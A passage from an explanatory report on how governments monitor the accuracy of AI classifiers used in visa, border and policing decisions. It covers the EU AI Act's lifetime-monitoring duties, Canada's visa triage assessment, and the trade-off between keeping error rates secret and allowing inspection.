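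How often an agency should check a classifier depends on how quickly each kind of evidence arrives, which is a more definite answer than the workshops could give for AI in general. An agency can learn from its data feeds every day and from a batch of 50 seeded tests every quarter. A monthly count of missed threats would be mostly noise, because only one or two would normally surface each month in the fictional visa system. With a single schedule for all three, the agency would either miss broken feeds for weeks or get constant false alarms about threats.

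### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets more specific duties than M-25-21. It classifies many tools for border control, policing and visa decisions as "high-risk". Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate enough for their purpose and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Article 72 requires the provider (whoever develops the system or puts it on the market under their own name) to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use.

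When outcomes appear late, a duty to monitor a system for its whole lifetime works better than a one-year deadline. But a vendor needs the agency's records to learn what happened to the people its system scored, and the Act exempts law-enforcement authorities' sensitive operational data from the monitoring duty. A company that sells a risk score to the police may therefore have to monitor its accuracy without learning which scores were wrong. An agency that builds its own system doesn't have this problem.

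Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions, but this duty covers systems that continue to learn after deployment. If an agency instead uses a fixed model and replaces it each year with one trained on the people the old model admitted, it could entrench the same mistakes, and the wording doesn't clearly cover this case.

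These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the change had taken effect.

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A visa classifier that looks for both terrorists and likely overstayers would still be covered, because national security isn't its only purpose. Under the Act as adopted, AI components already in service in the EU's large border and police databases, including those for visas and travel authorisations, had until the end of 2030 to comply.

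### Canada's visa triage

Canada publishes more about its visa classifier than most governments do. Its immigration department sorts temporary visa applications from abroad by complexity and automatically approves some applicants' eligibility. Only officers can refuse an application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's official impact assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit, a discussion site.

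The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it. Only nine of the risk questions require a long written answer. The system received a rating of level 2 out of 4, the level for moderate and reversible effects. That level requires measures such as a peer review, quarterly reviews, basic bias testing and a way for people to challenge decisions. Many of the supporting documents, including those on bias testing, are not public.

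Canada's National Research Council, which is separate from the US body that studied the polygraph, reviewed the model. It approved of a plan to retrain it every three months and suggested trying more complex models. The department kept its decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no questions, because it is easier to explain.

Retraining this often is possible because the labels arrive quickly. The reviewers describe refusals as the smaller class in the data, so the model apparently learned from officers' past decisions. Those decisions are only a proxy outcome, so a quarterly review can show whether the model still agrees with officers but not whether either is right. There is a further risk that the model would learn from its own decisions if automated approvals were added to the training data as correct.

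The department has some protection against the kind of loop that campaigners alleged in the UK. Officers don't see the triage rules or the system's analysis, so a rating can't sway them directly. They also screen each automatically approved applicant for admissibility, which includes security, and can reopen eligibility. A stronger check would be to send officers a random sample of automatic approvals as ordinary applications. If officers refused 20 of 1,000, the department could estimate the disagreement rate at about 2%, give or take a percentage point. It would still need records of overstays to find out whether the officers or the system had been right.

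The assessment rates the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automates only favourable decisions. Applicants' accounts are very different. One person wrote about a friend who was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds, although he had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, but their earlier application had failed. The refusal is reversible in the sense that Canada might approve them in a later year, but they would have missed the birth.

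We can't measure the classifier's accuracy from these posts. Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five forums, but only about 5% were in groups specific to temporary visas. People with refusals or long waits are probably more likely to post than people whose visas arrived on time. Officers made every refusal, so a bad one may have had nothing to do with the model. The posts are more useful for finding possible errors. If many people with similar files report the same strange refusal, the department can check those files.

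### Secrecy and inspection

Agencies have a good reason to keep some error rates secret. The classifier described earlier catches 90% of applicants with forged papers but only 30% of those with genuine papers who lie about their purpose. A criminal group that chose between the two methods at random would get 40% of its people through. If it knew these rates, it would use genuine papers every time and get 70% through.

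The Department of Justice (2025) withheld some details of its AI uses because they were sensitive for law enforcement, but said it had applied the freedom of information law's standard and leaned towards partial release. The department also acknowledged that its 2025 inventory was incomplete, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* notes that the public lists by design leave out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any national security use that is not public.

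This argument doesn't justify withholding everything. A terrorist learns little from the overall share of harmless travellers a system flags, but those travellers have a strong interest in knowing it. An agency could also publish the date of its last test, the number of cases in it and who carried it out. If a test reveals a weakness, the agency can delay publication until it has fixed it. Secrecy is an especially poor explanation for why Customs and Border Protection erased fields in July that it had published in January.

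Inspectors can examine the sensitive figures without publishing them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered 126 active AI uses from the IRS's internal inventory, 65 of which were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. In a supplement, GAO (2026) published details of 57 uses that could be made public. Similarly, under the EU's Act, police and immigration authorities that build their own high-risk systems keep the technical documents on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read them.

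Late outcomes also conflict with privacy, because an agency that wants to check today's applicants against fingerprints found in 2033 has to keep their files until then. MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says* reports that GAO asked OMB for guidance on auditing models that contain sensitive information and on storing data so that agencies can separate the sensitive parts. An agency could, for example, store scores and case details under a code number and keep the names elsewhere, joining the two only when new evidence produces a match.

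An inspector with full access still can't measure a classifier's accuracy if there are no outcomes to compare its decisions with. Inspectors therefore need the power to run their own tests, as the undercover teams did at US airport checkpoints, as well as to read documents.
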